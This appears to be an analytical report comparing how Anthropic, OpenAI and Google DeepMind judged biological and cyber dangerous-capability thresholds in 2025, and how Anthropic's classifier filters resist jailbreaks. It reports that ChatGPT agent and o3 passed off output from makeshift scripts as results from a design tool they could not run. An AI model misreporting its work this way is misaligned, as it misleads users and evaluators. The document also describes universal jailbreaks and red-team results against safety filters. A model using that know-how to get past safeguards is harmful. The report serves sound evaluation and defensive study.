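The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions by SecureBio that several developers use. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. Anthropic used that figure as its threshold and called the test saturated because every model it compared, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored above it. Ho and Berg think this is probably a mistake because the best score they knew of, 43.8% by OpenAI's o3, leaves plenty of room for improvement.

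Both descriptions can be right because they refer to different uses of the test. It could still measure progress from one model to the next, but it could no longer rule out a capability under Anthropic's threshold. LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biological research, had a similar problem. After trying it on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered LAB-Bench a valid rule-out test, yet it included the test again for the Claude 4 models with the same threshold.

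In the red-teaming, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days, looking for help the models could give an attacker. The exercise had no pass mark, and the specialists wrote a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding. Anthropic had written that Claude Sonnet 3.7's errors would have prevented success, without limiting this to many actors.

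Several of Anthropic's outside testers also reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Such reports are valuable because experts can notice abilities that no scoring scheme was designed to detect. But people who weren't involved in the testing cannot check them, and there was no threshold set in advance for how much difference was too much.

### What to conclude from conflicting results

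In its summary, Anthropic says Opus 4 has better knowledge in specific areas, uses tools better, and shows mixed performance on dangerous knowledge. It concludes that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but does not publish a formula for combining the tests.

How worrying these mixed results are depends on whether a weak point in the model's ability would stop an attacker. If an attacker has to complete every step with only the model's help, the model is only as useful as its weakest contribution, and the critical failures in every plan matter more than a high virology score. If the attacker can fill the gaps with textbooks, a more knowledgeable friend or another AI model, the high scores deserve more weight. Anthropic tested the model's contribution to some steps, but those tests could not establish how well real attackers would manage the rest.

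Because Anthropic carried the burden of proof, it only had to ask whether it could explain away the 83%, the expert reports and the narrow margin in the uplift trial, not whether the 83% or the 17 out of 33 was the better guide. It could not explain them away. A developer that required proof that the model had crossed the threshold would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same table, because the critical failures and the low knowledge score give ample reason to doubt that the model would help someone succeed.

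### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic had better grounds for ruling out the capability in Claude Sonnet 4 than in Opus 4, though the evidence was less clear-cut than the company's conclusion suggests. Sonnet 4's uplift ratio of 1.70 was well below 2.8 and not much above Claude Sonnet 3.7's 1.53. Deloitte's experts found it performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. The two kinds of evidence were consistent, and one of them involved people using the model.

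Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tests, both above the rule-out line of 50%. Anthropic wrote that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true, but a developer that carries the burden of proof needs a score below the rule-out line. Anthropic also claimed that Sonnet 4 "did not approach" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with two scores in the range where more testing is required.

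There was a precedent in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 69.7% on an earlier version of the virology evaluation and which Anthropic kept at ASL-2. The company acknowledged then that the test alone could rule ASL-3 neither in nor out. So in practice, Anthropic could clear a model despite a middling score on one test if the uplift trial and the experts were reassuring. That is a defensible way to weigh evidence, but it gives the company more discretion than the fixed thresholds suggest.

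The uplift trial's evidence is limited because participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

The case also relies on similarity to a model that the company had already cleared. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a developer can clear a long series of them this way and pass the threshold without noticing. Anthropic warns of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing the creative biology questions. The uplift trial guards against it because the trial's cutoff does not change from model to model.

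### Why Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Opus 4 also had to be below the next CBRN threshold, which a model reaches if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far below this threshold, based on three biological tests in which it did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7.

On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45% ± 8%, Sonnet 3.7 41% ± 10% and Sonnet 4 37% ± 8%. Anthropic had no clear threshold for this test, and all three models scored well above the roughly 10% that SecureBio's researchers expect from human experts. The company therefore took the similar scores as only weak evidence that Opus 4 had not greatly improved.

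The second test consisted of six computational biology tasks developed with the company Faculty.ai. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out bar on four tasks. Half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models exceeded the lower bound on the fifth task, and a substantial number did on the sixth. Anthropic found that the models could get very high scores on some tasks by looking up published results or remembering them from training, without the skills the test was meant to measure.

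One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning helpful-only snapshots. The expert found some uplift in at least one place but judged Opus 4 similar to a version of Sonnet 3.7 that was far from the threshold.

These results at least agree with each other. Opus 4 had often improved clearly on Sonnet 3.7 in the ASL-3 tests, but it did not in these. The ASL-4 threshold is also much higher, because a model must be more capable to help a state programme that already employs experts. Even so, the public evidence is thin: a test with no pass mark, a test with leaked answers and one expert's opinion. Anthropic also describes its work on the threat itself as preliminary. The company had not finished specifying ASL-4 safeguards, so the release depended on ruling out ASL-4 capability.

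A separate ASL-4 threshold concerns the ability to do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Every Anthropic researcher who responded to an internal survey agreed that Opus 4 did not meet this threshold, and the model scored well below the company's thresholds on most related tests.

### Epoch AI's criticism and Anthropic's response

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests showed that the risk was plausible and could not rule it out.

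Much of Ho and Berg's criticism is about secrecy. Readers cannot see the rubric for the uplift trial or learn how Anthropic arrived at 2.8 and 5, so they have to take the result on trust, even though a company has an incentive to test or report too little. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but not that this explains every omission. For example, the range of possible scores and the meaning of a ± sign would be of little use to anyone planning an attack.

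Ho and Berg also argue that the tests miss obstacles that sceptics consider decisive. Laboratory work takes hands-on skill, and a written plan does not show whether its author has it. An attacker also needs equipment and a place to work, which are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg do not fully endorse these objections, because expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

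Anthropic had disclosed a lot by industry standards. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had specified no clear risk threshold for any individual test. Anthropic's thresholds are easier to criticize because it published them. Anthropic was also the only company with a human uplift trial in a July 2025 comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

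Ho and Berg do not pursue one consequence of the criticism. If the tests reveal little about real danger, that supports a precautionary decision on Opus 4 but weakens the case for clearing Sonnet 4. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, companies usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe, and their tests understate what the models can do. Both problems matter more when a company withholds safeguards than when it applies them.

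Anthropic has not answered Epoch AI by name. Its closest reply is *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a September post that addresses similar doubts. The company agrees that written trials are "imperfect proxies" for real attempts but maintains that they show AI could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. In support, it reports that although every participant made critical failures, those who used Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group.

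Anthropic describes a small laboratory trial of hands-on skill from 2024, in which some participants had a version of Claude and others had only the internet. The trial found no evidence of uplift. But all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which Anthropic takes as a sign that practical skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

The trial had eight participants and fairly basic procedures, so it can't support much of a conclusion either way. A model also has little room to improve on a control group that already does well. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive on uplift and was helping to fund a larger laboratory study. In the post, it did not address the questions about the rubric or the origin of the 2.8 and 5 thresholds. Anthropic's changelog for the system card, which runs to September 2025, lists no change to the biological results.

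## Deciding when the tests are inconclusive: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no equivalent of Anthropic's default in the summer of 2025, so they had to use their own judgement when the tests were inconclusive.

### The biology tests for ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent is in the same family as o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. Its main advantage over o3 is that it can combine several tools over a long task. OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in the same category, but considers biological weapons potentially more severe and uses the results of biological tests as an indicator for both.

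OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers four sets of written questions, with expert scores for three of them.

| Questions | Expert scores | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the five stages of making a biological weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average 40% | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models |
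| 108 faulty laboratory protocols to correct | Median 42%; consensus 54% | Below 42%, but the best of the models |
| Multiple-choice questions on unpublished know-how | 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80%, like the other models |

The protocol questions are the only set on which OpenAI reports that the agent outscored every earlier model, and it still scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had already scored above the human average on the virology questions. A test that every recent model passes cannot rule out dangerous capabilities in a new one, as Anthropic had found with a harder version of the same questions.

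The agent did better than some experts and worse than others, but OpenAI does not say in the agent's system card which of these expert scores, if any, serves as an indicative threshold.

The browser also made the scores harder to interpret. A model that finds the answer to a test question online gets credit without showing that it can work through the problem, so OpenAI tried to remove such cases. It had already lowered one of o3's scores for this reason after further checks. The original figure, for a version of o3 with browsing, was 43% on the protocol questions, one point above the median scientist. A real attacker could search the web too, but would more often face a problem whose solution nobody has published.

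### What the outside experts found

Eight people from the biosecurity group SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of the agent. They judged it roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better on those that require finding and comparing many sources. They thought this ability gave the agent some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

The clearest result comes from World-Class Biology, a very difficult question set. SecureBio chose ten of its questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. A model with a 15% chance on each question would get four or more right about one time in twenty, so the difference is probably real. But SecureBio had picked the questions on which a model that searches well was most likely to beat o3.

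On 25 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent did no better than o3. It answered the ten easier questions and failed the fifteen that o3 usually fails. Two other question sets gave no usable comparison because the product seemed to change during testing. The agent began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, instead of after long chains of searching and reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI does not report repeating these tests. Under Anthropic's policy, such a problem would have counted against clearing the model.

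SecureBio's practical computer tasks also gave mixed results. The agent designed DNA fragments almost perfectly and got partway through a task that involved obtaining a pathogen despite an established control. It could not run a specialized design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real tool, which a novice would have trouble noticing. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

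OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. They considered it close to a specialist on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, but it was less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools.

These experts expected graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience to benefit most. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. They considered a resourceful, persistent novice the real threat.

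That is weak evidence that the agent had reached the High threshold, because the threshold concerns novices, but it is stronger evidence of a danger the threshold doesn't cover. OpenAI's threat analysis included a second route to harm, in which a model helps experts create, modify and use known biological threats. The company says it prepared for this route too before launch.

For the next threshold, Critical, OpenAI relied on the security research company Signature Science. Its experts tried to design new biological weapons with the model and rated none of the attempts as Critical. They found that the model could summarize the published literature well but offered little beyond existing resources for designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

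### The trial with novices

OpenAI ran a trial with people who resembled the novices described in its threshold. A contractor recruited participants with a background in science or engineering but not in biology. Each had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent and then took two one-hour quizzes on producing a biological agent, each requiring 10 to 15 long answers. They took one quiz with search engines and other resources but no language model, and a second with ChatGPT agent.

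| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to 15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to 11) |

OpenAI gives the averages with 95% margins of error. The intervals in the last column combine the two margins, which for abrin gives √(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 9 points either way. As a ratio, the uplift was 1.13 for abrin and 0.98 for anthrax.

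OpenAI had designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, or 0.6 times the typical spread of individual scores. It then tested whether the real effect was larger than this and obtained p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. If the true effect had been 0.6, results this low would have occurred only about 5% of the time for abrin and 1% for anthrax. The company therefore had good grounds to say that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting, but a moderate benefit on the abrin quiz remains possible.

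The trial does not show whether the model itself was below the threshold, because OpenAI ran it to test the safeguards. Participants used a pre-launch version of the product rather than the helpful-only version. If they learned little, the model may have been unable to help them, or it may have refused. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its trial of Opus 4, so OpenAI's lower ratios are not a sign that its model was less capable.

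The design has other weaknesses as a measure of capability. Everyone used the agent for the second quiz, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months of persistent questioning that OpenAI expects an attacker to need.

OpenAI had expert opinions on how much the unprotected agent might help a novice, but no trial in which novices used it. OpenAI accurately said it lacked definitive evidence, but this was partly because it had not run such a trial, which was the experiment most likely to provide that evidence.

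### The comparison with o3

The decision on ChatGPT agent followed a recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But when OpenAI released o3 three months earlier, it announced that the group had determined that neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini reached the High threshold in any category.

The agent and o3 scored similarly on most of the biology tests. On the protocol questions, o3 scored 43% in the results published with the decision not to treat it as High, while the agent scored below 42% in the results published with the decision to treat it as High. The later checks explain that reversal, but nobody would have guessed from the question sets alone that OpenAI had placed the two models on different sides of a threshold.

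If the models were about equally capable, OpenAI acted either too early on the agent or too late on o3. Arguably, though, it was right both times, because a written test of knowledge would miss much of what the agent could do. The agent could search, compare sources and carry out several steps in a single request, which novices find difficult. Two virologists from SecureBio, who spent about ten hours with it, said it gave more accurate references than earlier models and led them to information in obscure publications.

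OpenAI, however, based its decision less on such a difference than on the argument that a series of improvements could carry a model over the High capability threshold, even if each recent step looked minor. It described an "incremental improvement" over models that were "already on the cusp" of that level, and said it would take precautions now.

This reasoning guards against the frog-boiling effect that Anthropic had warned of. But it supports acting at some point in the series without identifying which one. The same reasoning applied to o3 if that model was already on the cusp in April and OpenAI could not show that it was safely below the threshold.

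The better explanation is that OpenAI used a different standard in July than in April. In April, the Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach the threshold. In July, OpenAI acted because it could not be sure that the agent was below it. Its framework allowed both approaches. OpenAI was about three months late with o3 by the July standard, but if a confirmed crossing is required, it was right about o3 and early with the agent. OpenAI does not explain in the agent's system card what had kept o3 below the threshold, and it still labelled o4-mini as "not a High capability model in biology".

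Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If the Safety Advisory Group had classified o3 as High in April, the company would have had to finish the full set of safeguards before releasing it. It had them ready by July, after more than a year of work. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that this affected the finding on o3, but a company in that position has a motive to read unclear results favourably.

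According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a monitor that looks for requests about dangerous materials and makes the models withhold the answer. The monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation, but the simulation did not include users who rephrase and try again. OpenAI had already taken this precaution for a model it considered below High, so classifying o3 late did less harm than it would have if the model had had no protection.

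### GPT-5 and the case for readiness

For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI repeated the short statement it had made about the agent but gave a different detailed explanation later in the system card. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to reach the threshold and that the company was acting "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for updates that might increase the model's capabilities.

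SecureBio's results fit that description. SecureBio ran each test ten times on the released models and compared the average scores with those of human experts, who answered questions matched to their specialities.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
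| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | None given |

OpenAI's newer model was ahead of o3 on one test, clearly behind on another and about level on two. SecureBio also compared helpful-only versions of the two models on longer tasks and by questioning them directly, and concluded that they were broadly similar. The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% on the human pathogen test, almost 11 points below the ordinary version. This is a reason to test both versions and take the higher score.

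OpenAI added a test, TroubleshootingBench, whose answers are harder to look up. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used in their own laboratories, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication, and wrote three questions per procedure about realistic mistakes. OpenAI did name its indicative threshold for this test, which was the 80th percentile score among twelve experts, or 36.4%. The highest-scoring model was gpt-5-thinking, one percentage point ahead of o3, but o3 still scored highest on the older questions about unpublished know-how.

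The British and American government institutes also tested the model's biological and chemical capabilities before release. OpenAI describes the weaknesses that the British institute found in its safeguards but does not report either institute's conclusions about what the model could do.

OpenAI placed o3 below High in April, but in August it treated gpt-5-thinking, a GPT-5 model, as High, even though outside specialists considered it much like o3. This makes it harder to maintain that OpenAI set the boundary for High at the agent's new abilities. By OpenAI's own account, gpt-5-thinking had probably not reached the threshold, so the company deliberately classified it early.

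Readiness is a reasonable ground for such a decision, and Anthropic had given a similar one for Claude Opus 4. But using it makes the classification less informative about the model. Someone who reads "High" as a measurement would conclude that GPT-5 was more dangerous than o3, and the biological tests do not support that conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's alert on Deep Think

Google DeepMind ran its full set of early warning evaluations, the tests that can set off an alert, on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models the company had already tested.

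As expected, Deep Think scored higher than the next best Gemini model on every public multiple-choice benchmark that Google DeepMind lists for biology and chemistry. Specialists asked it open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. They found its answers often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than those of earlier models, but it did not consistently help with all the steps where an attacker would be likely to get stuck.

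The company then had eight internal and seven external experts work through specific attack scenarios from beginning to end. The experts estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind says this exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, was the main reason it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

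The CBRN alert rested mainly on expert judgement, although an alert threshold is in principle a test score. Google DeepMind published no figure that the experts' estimates had to exceed, and it withheld the scenarios to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the decision was. Anthropic disclosed more, since readers could at least compare its uplift ratio with a published threshold.

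Outside testers were more reserved. In interim results, they reported better planning and some specific, usable technical help from Deep Think, but also errors and inconsistencies that only an expert would recognize. They found limitations similar to those of earlier Gemini models, which had failed to turn knowledge into complete, error-free procedures. As with ChatGPT agent, there was much better evidence that the model could help with some steps than that it could help with the whole task.

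Google DeepMind responded by monitoring the model's use, acting against abusive accounts, and taking measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers. The company also wrote a safety case, which is an argument that these measures adequately address the risk. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. The protection of the model's weights already met the standard in Google DeepMind's framework for this Critical Capability Level.

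In practice, Google DeepMind did nearly what it would have done if it had treated the level as reached, but it left the model's classification open. OpenAI's High classification settled how it would treat ChatGPT agent, whether or not anyone later resolved the scientific question. Google DeepMind recorded the result as "More evaluation needed" and said that a final assessment would follow. Readers could hold the company to that, but leaving the result open also meant that the safeguards rested on a choice about one model rather than on a rule for unresolved cases.

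### The cybersecurity alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think set off the cybersecurity alert for a Critical Capability Level called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches that level if it can cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less.

Google DeepMind could rule out this level for Deep Think because it had harder tests. Its main benchmark contained 48 challenges in skills an attacker needs, such as finding information about a target or staying hidden. Deep Think solved six of the eight easy challenges, 17 of the 28 medium ones and four of the 12 hard ones, which most resemble real attacks. Cybersecurity experts then read records of the attempts before deciding. For CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind had no comparable set of hard tasks that the model had clearly failed, so the alert left more doubt.

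These counts depend on the number of attempts as well as the model's ability, because a challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Deep Think had 50 attempts at each hard challenge. When Google DeepMind later credited the Gemini 2.5 models with six of the 12 hard challenges, it had allowed some of them 100 or 200 attempts. An alert threshold is therefore meaningful only with a rule for how many attempts testers must make.

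### Gemini 3 Pro and a redefined threshold

By November, Google DeepMind had evaluated a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the one for CBRN weapons, and that it reached no Critical Capability Level. The company also reported that Deep Think had turned out to be below the CBRN level.

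Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than its predecessors on questions about laboratory biology, and about the same on virology. But Google DeepMind had changed the definition of the threshold in September. The old definition concerned how much a model raised the abilities of people with few resources. The new one also covers groups with moderate resources, but requires that the help lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

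Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and how bad it would be. A model that greatly speeds up one step might have come close to the old level. Under the new definition, the same help counts for much less if almost every attacker would still fail at another step. Including better-resourced groups makes the threshold easier to reach, but requiring additional expected harm makes it harder. Google DeepMind considers the new version better calibrated to the real world, which is plausible. However, because the definition changed, comparing the two alert results does not show whether the danger rose or fell.

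The experts' findings also changed, from substantial uplift over web searches in parts of the process in August to only minimal uplift, mostly time saved, in November. In the November exercise, each stage of a scenario came with a summary of what an attacker could find on the internet, and the experts looked for help beyond that. Since the newer model is unlikely to contain less knowledge, a change in the method or in the definition of uplift probably accounts for much of the difference.

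Google DeepMind also drew on early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. The company gives no figures but counts the trial among the evidence that did not show uplift of the required kind. This controlled trial tested physical work, which none of the written tests did, though it used an older Gemini model.

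In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. It used an unintended shortcut in two of them, but Google DeepMind counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without it. Because the model had solved nearly all of these older challenges, the company relied on 13 new ones that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of them from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model was still below the Critical Capability Level.

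That conclusion is less certain than the score of zero makes it seem. The level concerns how much a model helps human attackers, who could take over at the stages where it fails. Google DeepMind had made a similar point in August, when it wrote that its tests of autonomous hacking could not rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1. The new challenges cover more phases of an attack, but a model that cannot complete a whole attack could still save attackers a lot of money on parts of it. The results were also preliminary.

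Under a change in the November report, if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, it now designates the model as having reached that level and applies safeguards accordingly. This rule would have made the Deep Think decision easier. It is close to Anthropic's default, and OpenAI used its discretion to reach a similar result in the summer.

### The decisions side by side

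The main evidence behind each decision was of a different kind, and only Anthropic published a numerical line for it.

| Developer and model | Main test | Line | Result | Decision | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Uplift trial without safeguards | Acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8 | 2.53 | Applied ASL-3 safeguards | "close enough that we can't rule it out" |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Question sets and expert assessments | No overall line published | Similar to o3, but better at combining sources | Treated as High | "a precautionary approach" |
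| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | Question sets and SecureBio's tests | No overall line published | Similar to o3 | Treated as High | "to ensure organizational readiness" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN scenarios with 15 experts | Alert threshold, no figure published | Alert reached | Added safeguards, left the level undecided | "More evaluation needed" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity challenges | Alert threshold, no figure published | Alert reached | Added safeguards and tested more often | "test at a higher frequency" |
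| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Cybersecurity challenges | Alert threshold, no figure published | 11 of 12 old hard challenges, 0 of 13 new ones | Kept safeguards, found the level not reached | "Alert threshold met" |

xAI, Meta and Amazon do not appear to have announced in 2025 that they were applying a threshold's safeguards because they could not rule out a crossing. xAI at least had reason to consider it, since SecureBio's tests for OpenAI put its Grok 4 at 51.4% on the human pathogen test and 51.7% on the molecular biology test, close to gpt-5-thinking and far above the human experts.

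## Switching on safeguards before they are known to be needed

To activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to make it hard to get help with weapons from the model and hard to steal its weights, since a thief could run the model without any filters. OpenAI had to do the same for ChatGPT agent. Both companies had started this work long before they had a model that required it.

### Why universal jailbreaks are the target

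A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. Such a jailbreak effectively removes the model's safeguards.

Novices need this kind of access because they can't check the answers and need help with many different steps, so a jailbreak that works on one question helps them little. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI reached a similar view with its own experts. Neither company's safeguards depend on withholding every fact about weapons, and Anthropic says it isn't trying to.

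Anthropic's policy requires protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. When the company wrote this, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for most AI models. Anthropic interprets the requirement as a promise to end that by putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledges that a stricter reading might require protection against every path, or complete protection against the most likely ones, but rejects both as disproportionate. Anthropic's interpretation is sensible, but the company chose it itself, and its policy sets no threshold for how well the protections must withstand testers' attacks.

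The approach also assumes that attackers need sustained help, though Anthropic is not certain of this. Someone might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without the model. The company provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis and admits that it offers less protection against them.

### The filters and what backs them up

ASL-3's real-time filters are language models known as Constitutional Classifiers. They get their name from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. Sharma and colleagues built the filters in three steps:

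1. They used a model without safety training to write questions and answers for each category in the constitution.
2. They varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. They trained one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs, and added harmless examples to reduce false alarms.

The output classifier updates its score with each new piece of text, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

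At launch, these filters covered only biological weapons. For other CBRN weapons, Claude Opus 4 still had its ASL-2 training, and Anthropic was considering extending the filters to some of them.

Anthropic expected some attacks to get through, so it added ways to detect and respond to them. More powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. This is too late to block an answer, but it can reveal that someone is using a jailbreak. A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Contractors also search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

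Once Anthropic has an example of an attack, it uses a language model to generate many variations and trains the classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from past attacks, split by date. Training on the earlier half reduced the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours. Deploying it can take days, and Anthropic allows one to ten days for a quick repair. Fixing a more basic weakness could take months.

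Anthropic expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days, or at most 73 days a year. The company considers this tolerable because an attacker would need help for much longer than a day and because most jailbreaks make the answers worse. But the figure is a forecast, and it would be much less reassuring if attackers needed only short periods of access.

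### How strong the filters are

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000. Participants had to get it to answer ten weapons questions. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, but nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

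Anthropic then trained a more usable version of the classifiers and tested it automatically on new jailbreak attempts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Anthropic also ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic later counted only one universal jailbreak from its bug bounty, presumably because a person can get through all the questions using more than one method.

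*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe, which takes little compute, first checks the calculations the main model is already doing as it writes. If the probe flags a conversation, a more powerful classifier examines the question and answer together. The first generation examined them separately, which attackers exploited. Because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the probe can raise more false alarms without annoying users.

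| | First generation, January 2025 | Successor, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours on the prototype, then a public challenge | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None in the first test, one later | None |

Testers made 198,000 attempts against the successor and found one high-risk vulnerability. The two refusal figures come from different traffic, so the improvement is approximate, but the drop in computation is too large for differences in traffic to matter much.

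Neither column describes the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 at its release, for which Anthropic reported only a "moderate" computing overhead. These filters were smaller than the classifiers in the public challenge, and Anthropic had set them to refuse fewer harmless requests. The company warns that they might therefore be less robust. The challenge had also tested protection against chemical weapons, while the launch filters covered biological ones.

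In Anthropic's automated tests, the launch version blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked against an early system, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. It also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. These are good results against known techniques, but they don't show how long a skilled person would need to find a new one. A bug bounty before the launch, which used the ASL-3 filters on Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested that more directly. The bounty and other red-teaming found "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it found remedies. The company does not give the number or the hours spent.

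The claim that jailbreaks make answers worse also has mixed support. Anthropic compared successful answers from the public challenge with an unprotected model's answers and wrote that the unprotected model scored "consistently much higher". It scored higher on seven of the eight questions, but on the other, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the unprotected model's averaged 4.4. Participants also had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

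In a separate trial, 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience planned how to obtain a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. Even with an extra day, the jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model much less useful. With eight people per group, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks would reduce a model's usefulness as much.

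### Protecting the weights

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs access to model weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra review.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a low limit makes stealing them slow, which leaves more time to notice the theft. For example, copying one terabyte takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second but more than 11 days at a megabyte per second. Anthropic called its launch limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until undetected theft would be very difficult.

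The security measures are harder to judge from outside than the filters, because Anthropic published test results for the filters but mostly listed controls and certifications for security. It did report that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10% range it had expected ASL-3 to require. That figure measures effort and is weak evidence of whether the security would stop a thief.

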